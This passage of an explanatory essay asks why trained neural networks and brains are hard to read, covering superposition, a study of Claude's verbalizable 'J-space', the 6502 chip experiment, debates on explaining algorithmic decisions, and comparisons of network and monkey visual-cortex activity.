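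Some evidence suggests that a trained network can't be described very briefly. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers can't readily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, or weights. The compressed versions are no easier to read. But AlexNet, a well-known network for the same task, had 60 million weights, so much of a trained network is evidently dispensable. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that when a network stops relying on memorised examples during training and suddenly begins to generalise, its shortest description typically shrinks. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find a compact way to describe trained networks.

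Their argument also has a gap, because a long description can still be easy to read. Nobody can summarise a telephone directory, because no rule predicts people's numbers, but anyone can look up one number in it. Similarly, someone who asks why a network misclassified one photograph needs an account of only the part of its learning that affected that result. To explain why even this is hard to get, we need to know how networks store what they learn.

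### Learned systems that people can read

The program that fits a straight line to the prices of flats is both learned and readable, but it is an easy case because it has only two numbers. Nautilus describes a harder case at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, where a team wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would probably develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat the others as outpatients. Of the several kinds of learning program the team tried, neural networks were right most often, but another method produced decision trees, which doctors could read as rules. One of the rules was to send home pneumonia patients who also had asthma.

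This was dangerous advice, because asthma makes pneumonia worse. The hospital had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they did so well that its records made asthma look protective. Rich Caruana and his colleagues, who reported the case, thought the networks had certainly learned the same thing, but nobody could have found it by reading the weights.

Both methods learned patterns from patient records, but only one produced an opaque system. The popular claim should therefore be narrowed to say that learning tends to produce an opaque system when good predictions require a very large number of adjustable connections. The hospital's networks were more accurate, which fits this narrower claim. Even then there are exceptions, such as the network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock, whose method researchers eventually worked out.

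### A chip that neuroscience could not read

To test whether learning is necessary for opacity, we need systems that nobody trained. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the chip as neuroscientists analyse a brain.

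Engineers already know how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and then fetches the next. An instruction might, for example, add the numbers in two small stores called registers. The part that adds is made of simpler adding circuits, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful analysis would have recovered some of this.

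Jonas and Kording first removed one transistor at a time, the way neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game when removed. Each of these helps with some simple operation, such as adding, that one game happened to need, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

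Other methods were also misleading. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, much as cells in the visual cortex respond to bars at a certain angle, but the ones the researchers examined had no direct role in setting brightness. Average activity across regions of the chip had rhythms like brain waves, which were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence each other found some real connections but missed an obvious one. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but this doesn't explain how the chip computes.

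The chip isn't opaque, since engineering students learn a short account of how it works. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas says that, unlike anything in biology, "we understand it on every level". In the experiment, a set of methods failed to find that account, which is little evidence that a designed system can be as opaque as a learned one. The experiment does show that the brain might have a simpler account than neuroscientists have found so far.

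Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that an engineer could describe the chip module by module, but nobody knows whether the brain divides up this way, and the chip study doesn't show that it does. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too far from chips to brains. They also think removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of running a game.

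The roundworm *C. elegans* is a better test. It has only 302 neurons, and its genes largely determine how they connect. Neuroscientists published its wiring diagram in 1986 but still can't fully explain how it produces the worm's behaviour. Some of the difficulty is that the diagram doesn't give the strength of each connection. Still, a nervous system can evidently be hard to read even when learning did little to shape its wiring.

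Nautilus describes a circuit that was similarly hard to understand. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used software to rearrange the circuit's components thousands of times until it could tell two musical tones apart. The result used fewer parts than a human engineer would have needed. Some parts weren't physically connected to the rest, yet the circuit failed without them. Thompson eventually found that they affected their neighbours through slight electromagnetic interference, which engineers normally try to prevent.

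Thompson's circuit, the worm and a trained network all came from processes that keep whatever works. An engineer usually has to understand a part before building it, but evolution and gradient descent can produce parts that nobody understands. Learning is therefore one way to build a system without understanding it, which is the best reason to expect learned systems to be opaque.

### Whether size is enough

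Size looks like a simpler explanation than pattern learning. AlexNet has 60 million weights, and the computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Nautilus that to claim some understanding of the network, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers".

A system with many parts can still be explained. A modern phone chip has more than ten billion transistors, but its designers can explain it because they built it from repeated modules with known functions. A balloon full of air contains far more molecules than a brain has cells, yet a few quantities such as temperature and pressure describe it well. Lillicrap and Kording explain that this works for a gas because molecules of the same gas are interchangeable and carry no trace of their past, but that it may fail for a brain because each cell may be unique and carry traces of events as far back as birth.

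Size therefore matters most when the parts differ in ways that no simple scheme describes. Training produces many such differences, but so does chance. Before training, the cat network's weights are random, and nobody can briefly explain why it scores one photograph 0.3 and another 0.6. The network is already too complicated to follow, but this doesn't bother anyone because its scores are useless. Training then adds a skill that people want explained.

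### Features that share units

A telephone directory is easy to use because each number has its own line. Networks often don't store what they learn like this. Suppose a layer has four units, A, B, C and D, and has to represent six things. If every thing had its own unit, there would be room for only four, but there are six ways to choose a pair of units:

| Thing | Active units |
|---|---|
| Cat | A and B |
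| Car | A and C |
| Piano | A and D |
| Balloon | B and C |
| Shoe | B and D |
| Tree | C and D |

Someone who watches only unit A will see it respond to cats, cars and pianos, which have nothing obvious in common. Some scenes are also ambiguous. A cat in a tree and a shoe in a car both activate all four units, so the next layer can't distinguish them. The arrangement works as long as few of the things appear together. Packing more features into a layer than it has units is called superposition. Real networks have thousands of units with graded activity, so they can fit in many more features with less confusion.

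Superposition fills the gap in Lillicrap and Kording's argument. Even if a single fact decided the network's answer, an investigator couldn't look it up, because the units that represent it also represent many other things. Nothing in ordinary gradient descent keeps each feature in a separate place, as a chip designer would. Hasson and colleagues note that spreading features out lets a network store more and work better when damaged, so training may well favour it.

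Researchers can partly remove this cause of opacity by using another program to separate the overlapping patterns. Gyges describes how Anthropic found a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in its Claude model. When the researchers held that pattern at a high level, Claude talked about the bridge whether or not it was relevant.

It is less clear how much of this applies to the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary on a recent study of Claude, mentions recordings from the prefrontal cortex that hint at a similar code of overlapping patterns. But Dehaene and Naccache think the brain probably also evolved specialised cells for sharing information over long distances. If so, brains and networks may be hard to read for partly different reasons.

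### Getting from a state to speech

A direct explanation for why a system can't report on itself is that most of its activity can't influence what it says. Being hard for outsiders to read doesn't explain this. Even in a language model, much of the activity might never affect what the model can say about itself.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the activity that does have such a route, mostly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity affects the model's final layer, now or later in the text, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

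J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in this layer)

Combining J with the model's output weights gives a pattern of activity for each word in the vocabulary. Adding the pattern for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "spider" at some point. Because J is averaged across texts, the patterns reflect what the model is generally ready to output, rather than connections that exist in only one text. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activity that a few of these patterns can describe.

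The J-space also played a part in silent reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The spider pattern appeared in its middle layers, though the word "spider" was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected new answer for 70% of 50 such questions.

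The same method can show whether one piece of activity drives both a model's behaviour and its report. Researchers would need to know this about GPT-4o's choices for Macbeth. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" pattern for "French". The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The pattern controlled what the model reported about the language and inferred from it, but not its ability to write it.

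Claude can also learn to break lines at a regular width, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains. While Claude was continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and Claude answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but the same replacement did not change where Claude broke lines.

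The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity at any layer. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the activity that represented each item into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping only the inside part put a different item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the outside part did so in 5%, even though that part accounted for about 14 times as much of the variation.

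### The same division in people

The researchers took the idea from a theory of human consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop it, trace it to the psychologist Bernard Baars. According to the theory, specialised systems in the brain do most of their work separately and unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a global workspace, which makes it available to all of them, including those that produce speech. People can then report it, hold it in mind or use it for a new task. The workspace can hold only a little information, which would explain why people concentrating on something else can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

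In the brain, this entry is sudden. About a quarter of a second after someone sees something just strong enough to notice, activity either spreads widely and lasts or quickly dies away. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar when they fed Claude blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about two-fifths of the way through the network, activity mostly settled on one country or the other.

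The theory suggests that literate adults can't say how they tell a 6 from an 8 because only the answer enters the workspace, not the steps that produced it. Similarly, when a Claude model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results, 21 and 42, appeared in the J-space in the right order. A person could report those numbers too, but she probably couldn't say how she knew that 4 and 17 make 21.

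If this account is right, learning from patterns doesn't make a process unreportable. Claude learned both to write Spanish and to name the language through training, but only naming it depends on the J-space. Even the length of a line can move into the J-space when a question requires it. No one had to train the J-space on purpose, because it was already present in a model trained only to predict text.

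Learning may still affect what a system can report. With practice, people stop thinking about the steps of a skill such as changing gear. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a behaviour might similarly bypass the J-space if training has reinforced it enough, though they haven't tested this. If so, long practice at one task, rather than learning from examples in general, would limit what the system can report.

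The comparison with people has limits. The brain keeps information in its workspace by sending signals round in loops, while a transformer passes activity through its layers once for each word. The J-space holds about 25 word patterns at a time, perhaps amounting to six separate ideas, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache are also not neutral judges. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that their model inspired much of the work, and they discussed the findings with one of its researchers during the project. Other scientists explain conscious access differently. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example in an open model and concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

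### Features without names

A system may also use features that nobody has a word for. The face-recognition network that Hasson and colleagues discuss reduces each photograph from 145,200 numbers to 128, and photographs of the same person end up with similar sets of numbers. The numbers don't stand for things like the length of a nose, so even a list this short explains very little. People have the same trouble describing a friend's face well enough for a stranger to pick it out of a crowd.

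Gurnee and colleagues' method has this limitation too, because it finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary. For example, "prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words. At some points in the network, the researchers can't make sense of the words the method finds.

Such a feature is easy to misname. Yosinski found a unit in a network that seemed to respond to faces. His program could start from random dots and adjust them until a unit responded as strongly as possible. When he restricted it to images that looked roughly natural, the results were ghostly but recognisable. Without that restriction, the images that produced the strongest responses from units in AlexNet mostly looked like static. "Face" may describe how such a unit responds to ordinary photographs without fully describing what it detects.

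Learning does help explain the lack of names. Jonas and Kording point out that engineers have a name for every module of their chip, as one would expect when people planned the parts. Gradient descent can find a useful feature that nobody has thought of, and researchers then have to invent a name for it.

### Full access without an account

Brains and artificial networks are both hard to read, but engineers have much fuller access to the networks. They can copy a network, repeat its training and change any weight. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) notes that they can also know the activity of every unit, the learning rule and every example the network has seen. The paper still asks what it would mean to understand such a network, which suggests that complete data isn't enough.

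Neuroscientists have far from complete data on a living human brain. They can't record all of its cells, copy it or raise it again without one childhood experience. Dehaene and Naccache say that swapping one conscious thought for another, as Gurnee and colleagues did with patterns in Claude, "remains a dream for neuroscientists". The brain may therefore be hard to read partly because measurements are missing, which can't be why a network is hard to read.

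However, people can tell a researcher something about their choices that someone who only observed those choices would miss. The evidence that language models can do this is much weaker. People may therefore be harder to inspect than models but able to reveal more when asked, which makes it hard to say which is more opaque.

### Whether people's opacity excuses machines

The analogy is useful in arguments about regulation. If a bank uses a neural network to refuse someone a loan and that person wants to know why, the network's defenders can reply that a human loan officer couldn't fully explain such a decision either.

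In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues published a careful version of this reply. They argued that people who demand very detailed explanations of algorithmic decisions overestimate how transparent human decisions are. When a judge explains a sentence, we accept reasons such as the seriousness of the offence and don't ask about her neurons. They concluded that algorithmic decisions should still be explained, but with the same kind of reasons rather than an account of the algorithm's inner workings.

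Human reasons are often better than the argument suggests, as the experiments on choosing homes showed. Someone usually has to construct a network's reasons afterwards. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds readable models, told Nautilus that a complex model could have many explanations and asked, "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?" A reason such as "your income was too low" is useful to the applicant only if income affected the decision.

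The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure replied in 2021 that societies check individual minds rather than simply trusting them. Judges, for example, have to give reasons in public, and other courts can overturn their decisions. So a fair comparison would be between an algorithm and a human decision-maker who is subject to these safeguards. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that in some situations we should demand more transparency from algorithms than from people.

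Even if people and machines were equally bad at explaining themselves, that wouldn't by itself justify asking less of machines, because we could ask more of people instead. Institutions already do this when they require officials to give written reasons for important decisions.

The best reason to accept an opaque machine is that people can test it in ways they can't test each other. The Pittsburgh team could have run its networks on a thousand patient records, then run them again with only the asthma entry changed. A doctor given the same test would notice that the records were repeated and remember her earlier answers. The test could have exposed the networks' mistake without any explanation from them, but only if someone had thought to check asthma, whereas people spotted the problem in the readable rules without looking for it.

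## Whether likeness lets one system explain the other

If a network solves a problem the way a brain does, researchers could learn about the brain by doing experiments on the network that they can't do on a person. People also reason in the other direction, expecting a network to behave a certain way because humans do. Both inferences need more support than the fact that brains and networks learn from examples.

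### Predicting the activity of a monkey's neurons

The inferior temporal cortex (IT) is the highest of the brain areas that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. Some of its neurons respond mainly to faces or chairs, while others respond to a mixture of pictures that is hard to describe. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues predicted many of these responses with a network they had chosen only for how well it classified objects.

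They showed two macaques 5,760 pictures of objects such as boats, faces and tables against unrelated backgrounds, and recorded the responses at 168 sites in IT. They ran the same pictures through the network, then used linear regression to find, for each site, the weighted sum of the network's units that best matched the site's responses to some of the pictures.

Suppose the network has just two units. One picture gives them activities of 1 and 0, and the site responds with 10 spikes. Another gives them 0 and 1, and the site responds with 4. Weights of 10 and 4 fit both pictures. If a new picture gives both units an activity of 0.5, the prediction is:

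10 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 7 spikes

The researchers tested their predictions on pictures they had not used in the regression. No prediction can be perfect, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the monkey sees the same picture. If this noise makes up 20% of the variation at a site, and the predictions account for 40% of the variation, they explain half of the 80% that can be predicted. On this measure, the network's top layer explained 48.5% at the median site, nearly twice as much as the best rival model.

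Yamins and colleagues concluded that evolution and development had selected IT for recognising objects, and that selecting networks for the same ability makes them resemble it. They had also tested thousands of smaller networks, and those that classified objects better tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among designs they had selected for classification.

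The task alone didn't explain the match, though. A hypothetical model given only the category of each picture predicted IT less well than the network did. The layered layout, which engineers had borrowed from the visual cortex, apparently contributed too. Backpropagation did not contribute, because the team found its network by searching through designs and keeping those that classified well. The match is therefore no evidence about how the brain corrects its connections.

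### What a match can prove

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find a logical mistake in many claims based on matches between network and brain activity. If a network works as the brain does, its activity should match the brain's, but a match can also occur when the network works differently. Similarly, a clock that runs on a microchip can show the same time as one that runs on cogs, but taking it apart would teach you nothing about cogs.

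They also think researchers apply the argument selectively. Researchers count a good match as support for the network as a model of the brain. But when a network makes a mistake that no person would make, researchers rarely conclude that the network is the wrong kind of model. Instead, they say it needs different training or an extra mechanism.

Guest and Martin are right that a match isn't proof, but it can still be evidence. Its strength depends on how often networks that work differently from the brain would match equally well. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a network works like IT, and that a network that does would pass a matching test 90% of the time. If networks that work differently also pass 45% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the chance after a pass as:

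(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.45) = 0.18

If they pass only 5% of the time, it is:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67

Networks trained on different tasks match parts of the visual system. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* describes a model that learned to predict its next input from recent input. The model did at least as well as networks trained to recognise objects at predicting how neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to films of natural scenes. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* reports that a related network matched the mouse visual cortex more closely than the alternatives did.

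Neither result concerns IT, so object recognition may still be the best account of what IT is for. But at least two different tasks produce a match to V1, so a match alone is not enough to identify the task that shaped a brain area.

Scores have also risen since 2014. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports a noise-corrected correlation of 0.88 between a network's predictions and responses in IT. Squaring this gives about 77% of the explainable variation, compared with 48.5% in 2014, if the two measures are otherwise comparable. A higher score rules out more rival models, but not one that reaches the same activity by another route.

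In 2025, Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre argued that the trend Yamins and colleagues found had reversed. As networks reached or passed human accuracy at recognising objects, they became worse at predicting the responses of primate neurons, perhaps because they relied on visual features that primates don't use. If they are right, getting better at recognising objects makes networks more like brains only up to a point.

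Nima Hadidi, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues found a different problem in research on language. Brain signals change slowly, so two recordings made seconds apart look alike. Some researchers had shuffled their recordings before setting some aside for the test, so many test recordings were made close in time to ones used in the regression. A simple model that captured only how close together in time the recordings were could then score as well as a language model.

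Jenelle Feather and colleagues proposed a stricter standard: a network should resemble an animal's brain as closely as another animal's brain does. This would at least give the scores a meaningful target. If one monkey's neurons explained only 60% of the variation in another's, a network's score of 48.5% would be quite good.

### Heat from a lightbulb

The explanation based on a shared task assumes that evolution or learning improved the brain at that task in particular. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko argues that researchers assume this too readily. Many things a brain can do are side effects of abilities it acquired for other reasons.

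She imagines a scientist who has never seen a lightbulb and notices that it gives off heat. To explain this, the scientist builds a radiator, a device that is good at giving off heat. The two are alike in some ways, since both warm up when you connect them to electricity. But the radiator won't help the scientist understand why the bulb sends current through a thin wire inside a glass container. To understand that, the scientist has to know that the bulb's purpose is to give light.

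Human brains did not evolve to play chess, so people must play it with abilities they have for other purposes. Engineers built the computer Deep Blue only for chess, and it beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through far more positions than a person could.

A task can also be too narrow. A network that learns only to tell zebras from tigers might treat everything black and white as a zebra. People can't rely on color alone because they also have to tell zebras from chessboards and pedestrian crossings.

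Elber-Dorozko makes a similar complaint about the pictures that Yamins and colleagues used, which showed objects such as chairs against random backgrounds. Brains presumably became good at recognising objects in their usual surroundings, in scenes that move. This objection is weaker than the lightbulb example suggests, because recognising a chair in an odd place is still recognising an object, whereas giving heat is not giving light. She allows that the network may be a plausible model of the first moment of seeing, before signals return from higher brain areas.

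The philosopher Rosa Cao and Yamins argue that a difficult task has few good solutions, so any two systems that perform it well probably have something important in common. Elber-Dorozko replies that chess is also difficult, yet Deep Blue and people play it differently.

Deep Blue isn't a decisive counterexample, since it was not a neural network and did not learn chess as people do. AlphaZero, a network that learned by playing against itself, is a fairer test. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that they could read many human chess concepts from its activity. This supports Cao and Yamins, but the evidence is correlational, and correlations can mislead. In 2018 Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein built a model of decision-making that did not compute the value of each action, yet standard analyses still found signs of those values in its activity.

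### Judging networks by the research they make possible

Doerig and colleagues agree that one network's score means little by itself, since even random networks can explain some brain activity. But they think it is a mistake to judge the whole approach by the successes and failures of today's networks. They call the approach "neuroconnectionism", a research programme in which scientists use networks to state and test ideas about the brain.

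The term "research programme" comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Researchers in a programme share core assumptions that they don't test directly, but use to produce hypotheses they can test. The programme is healthy as long as it keeps producing new predictions, some of which turn out to be right.

Astronomers, for example, did not give up Newton's laws when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. They suspected an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit and replaced Newton's.

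A prediction about a network always depends on several assumptions, so when it fails, the fault may lie with the training pictures or the network's layout rather than with the use of networks in general. This partly answers Guest and Martin's complaint about selective reasoning. But researchers who can always blame another assumption may spend years defending a false theory, as astronomers did when they searched for a nonexistent planet, Vulcan, to reconcile Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory of gravity.

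The programme has some good results. Researchers have used networks to design pictures that made neurons in V4, an area that supplies IT, respond more strongly than they did to any natural picture tested. Researchers have also compared networks that differed only in whether signals could loop back, and those with loops better matched human reaction times and how human brain activity changes over time.

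The designed pictures are better evidence than an ordinary match, because the researchers used the network to change what the neurons did. Still, a model can make useful predictions without resembling what it predicts. In the 1870s, Lord Kelvin designed a machine that predicted the tides with wheels and pulleys, which don't correspond to anything in the sea. Comparing networks with and without loops does more to explain the brain, because it tests which feature of a network is responsible for the match. Doerig and colleagues call their programme "highly progressive", but they work in it themselves. The reversal that Linsley and colleagues describe seriously challenges any version of the programme that relies on networks designed by engineers.

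### What AI's success suggests about human learning

Rothschild draws a lesson from AI that doesn't depend on matching units to neurons. He asks what we would learn about people if today's AI were a useful model of human learning, and leaves the question of whether it is to other researchers. His answer is a modest form of associationism, which holds that learning consists mainly of gradually strengthening and weakening associations.

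Associationists have long believed that people learn very different subjects in the same basic way. Other theorists also propose a single way of learning, such as testing hypotheses, but their learners need a different set of hypotheses for each subject. Gradient descent works the same way on pictures, language and games. It also corrects errors in small steps, as many associationists thought animals did when they learned.

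Rothschild's best argument answers the old objection that associative learning is too weak to produce human thought. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. That is hard to believe now that networks solve difficult mathematical problems. The argument doesn't require networks to be much like brains, because one working example is enough to refute a claim of impossibility.

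But it refutes only a claim about what gradual learning can achieve with plenty of experience. A critic can still say that gradual learning could not produce a fluent speaker's full abilities from the roughly 100 million words a young person has heard. The small models in the BabyLM Challenge have learned a good deal of grammar from that much text, which answers only part of this objection.

Rothschild does not extend his associationism to everything a trained network does. A chatbot doesn't change its weights when it works through a problem step by step, and he thinks this process looks more like reasoning than conditioning. A network's architecture also shapes what it can learn, and twentieth-century associationists had nothing like convolutional networks or the transformer's attention.

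He also doesn't think AI shows that babies start without any preparation for particular subjects. Evolution could have given them both a general way of learning and some early grasp of numbers or other people's actions. Cannell's view that people learn all their significant mental algorithms therefore needs separate evidence.

### Arguing from brains to networks

In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised programmers who expected their neural networks to become intelligent because the brain is also a massively parallel network. He pointed out that earthworms have neurons too, and that artificial neurons are very different from biological ones. His main argument was that two things with one property in common need not share another. He advised looking at how a thing works inside instead of reasoning from what it resembles.

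Later that year, in *Failure By Analogy*, he suggested testing whether you could show, by reasoning about your network alone as if brains had never existed, that it will have the ability you want. The Wright brothers watched birds, but he was fairly confident that birds did not appear in their final calculations.

Neural networks have since done far more than most people expected in 2008, so the programmers' optimism looks better than it did, but their reasoning does not. The networks of 2008 also had many simple units and adjustable connections, so this resemblance to the brain cannot explain why later networks did so much better. Larger networks, more data and new designs can explain the improvement.

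But Yudkowsky's test is too strict. Nobody could have shown by calculation that training a network to predict the next word would produce a good conversationalist, so researchers had to build one to find out. The brain gave them a reason to try, because it proved that a huge network of slow, simple cells can hold a conversation, though it didn't guarantee that any particular artificial network would.

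Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew a more specific contrast in *Animals vs Ghosts*, an October 2025 blog post responding to Patel's interview with Sutton. A newborn zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has prepared it. It could never learn to run in time by moving its legs at random. A language model starts by predicting an enormous amount of human writing, which Karpathy considers a poor substitute for evolution. He calls such models "ghosts", imperfect copies of what people have written. He thinks they might become more like animals or remain as different from them as planes are from birds.

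If Karpathy is right, a language model can resemble people because it has copied them, even if it learns in a completely different way. For example, a chatbot that commits the gambler's fallacy may have picked up the mistake from people's writing. You could then expect other chatbots trained on similar text to repeat it, but you would have no reason to expect it from a network trained only on the results of coin tosses.

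### A prediction that succeeds

The brain processes what we see in stages, with V1 responding mainly to edges and V4 to more complicated features before the signals reach IT. Someone who knew only this might predict that a network trained to recognise objects would process images in similar stages, in the same order.

There is a causal reason to expect this. Each layer can use only what the layer before it supplies, and a network can build a chair-leg detector out of edge detectors, but not the reverse. The prediction would make sense even if the network's weights changed by a method that no brain uses.

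Yamins and colleagues found that their network's next-to-last layer matched V4 best, explaining 51.7% of the variation there, while the top layer matched IT best. They chose the network without using recordings from either area. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares networks trained on many different tasks. In most of them, the layer that best matched V4 was higher than the one that best matched V1.

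In a network with the same layout but random weights, V1 and V4 matched the same layer. This was also true of networks trained to find edges or solve jigsaw puzzles. The order therefore depends partly on what the network has learned to do, not only on having layers or on engineers having copied the visual cortex.

### A prediction that fails

A network that has learned what pandas look like from examples, as people do, may still fail to recognise a panda that a person would recognise. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that a network had labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence and changed the brightness of every point by an amount too small to see. The network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

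They found the change with the same calculus used to train a network, but they kept the weights fixed and changed the photograph to raise the loss.

Suppose the score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of the 150,000 numbers that make up a small colour photograph, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Brightness runs from 0 to 1. Someone raises every number that has a positive weight by 0.005 and lowers every other number by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.00005 to the score, but all of them push it in the same direction:

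150,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 7.5

That could easily be enough to change the answer. A real network has many layers, but small changes can add up in a similar way.

The prediction failed because learning from examples, as both people and networks do, doesn't determine which features a learner will use. Training favours anything that helps to separate pandas from gibbons in the photographs, including faint patterns that people never notice. To predict that a network will ignore such patterns, you would need to know that its training or design prevents it from using them. The curriculum experiment with pictures of bugs was different because the researchers had an explanation for why the order of examples should matter, and tested it on new people and networks.

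Guest and Martin note that some researchers see something human in these mistakes. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that pictures altered to fool networks also misled people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second. People who have longer to look still see the panda.
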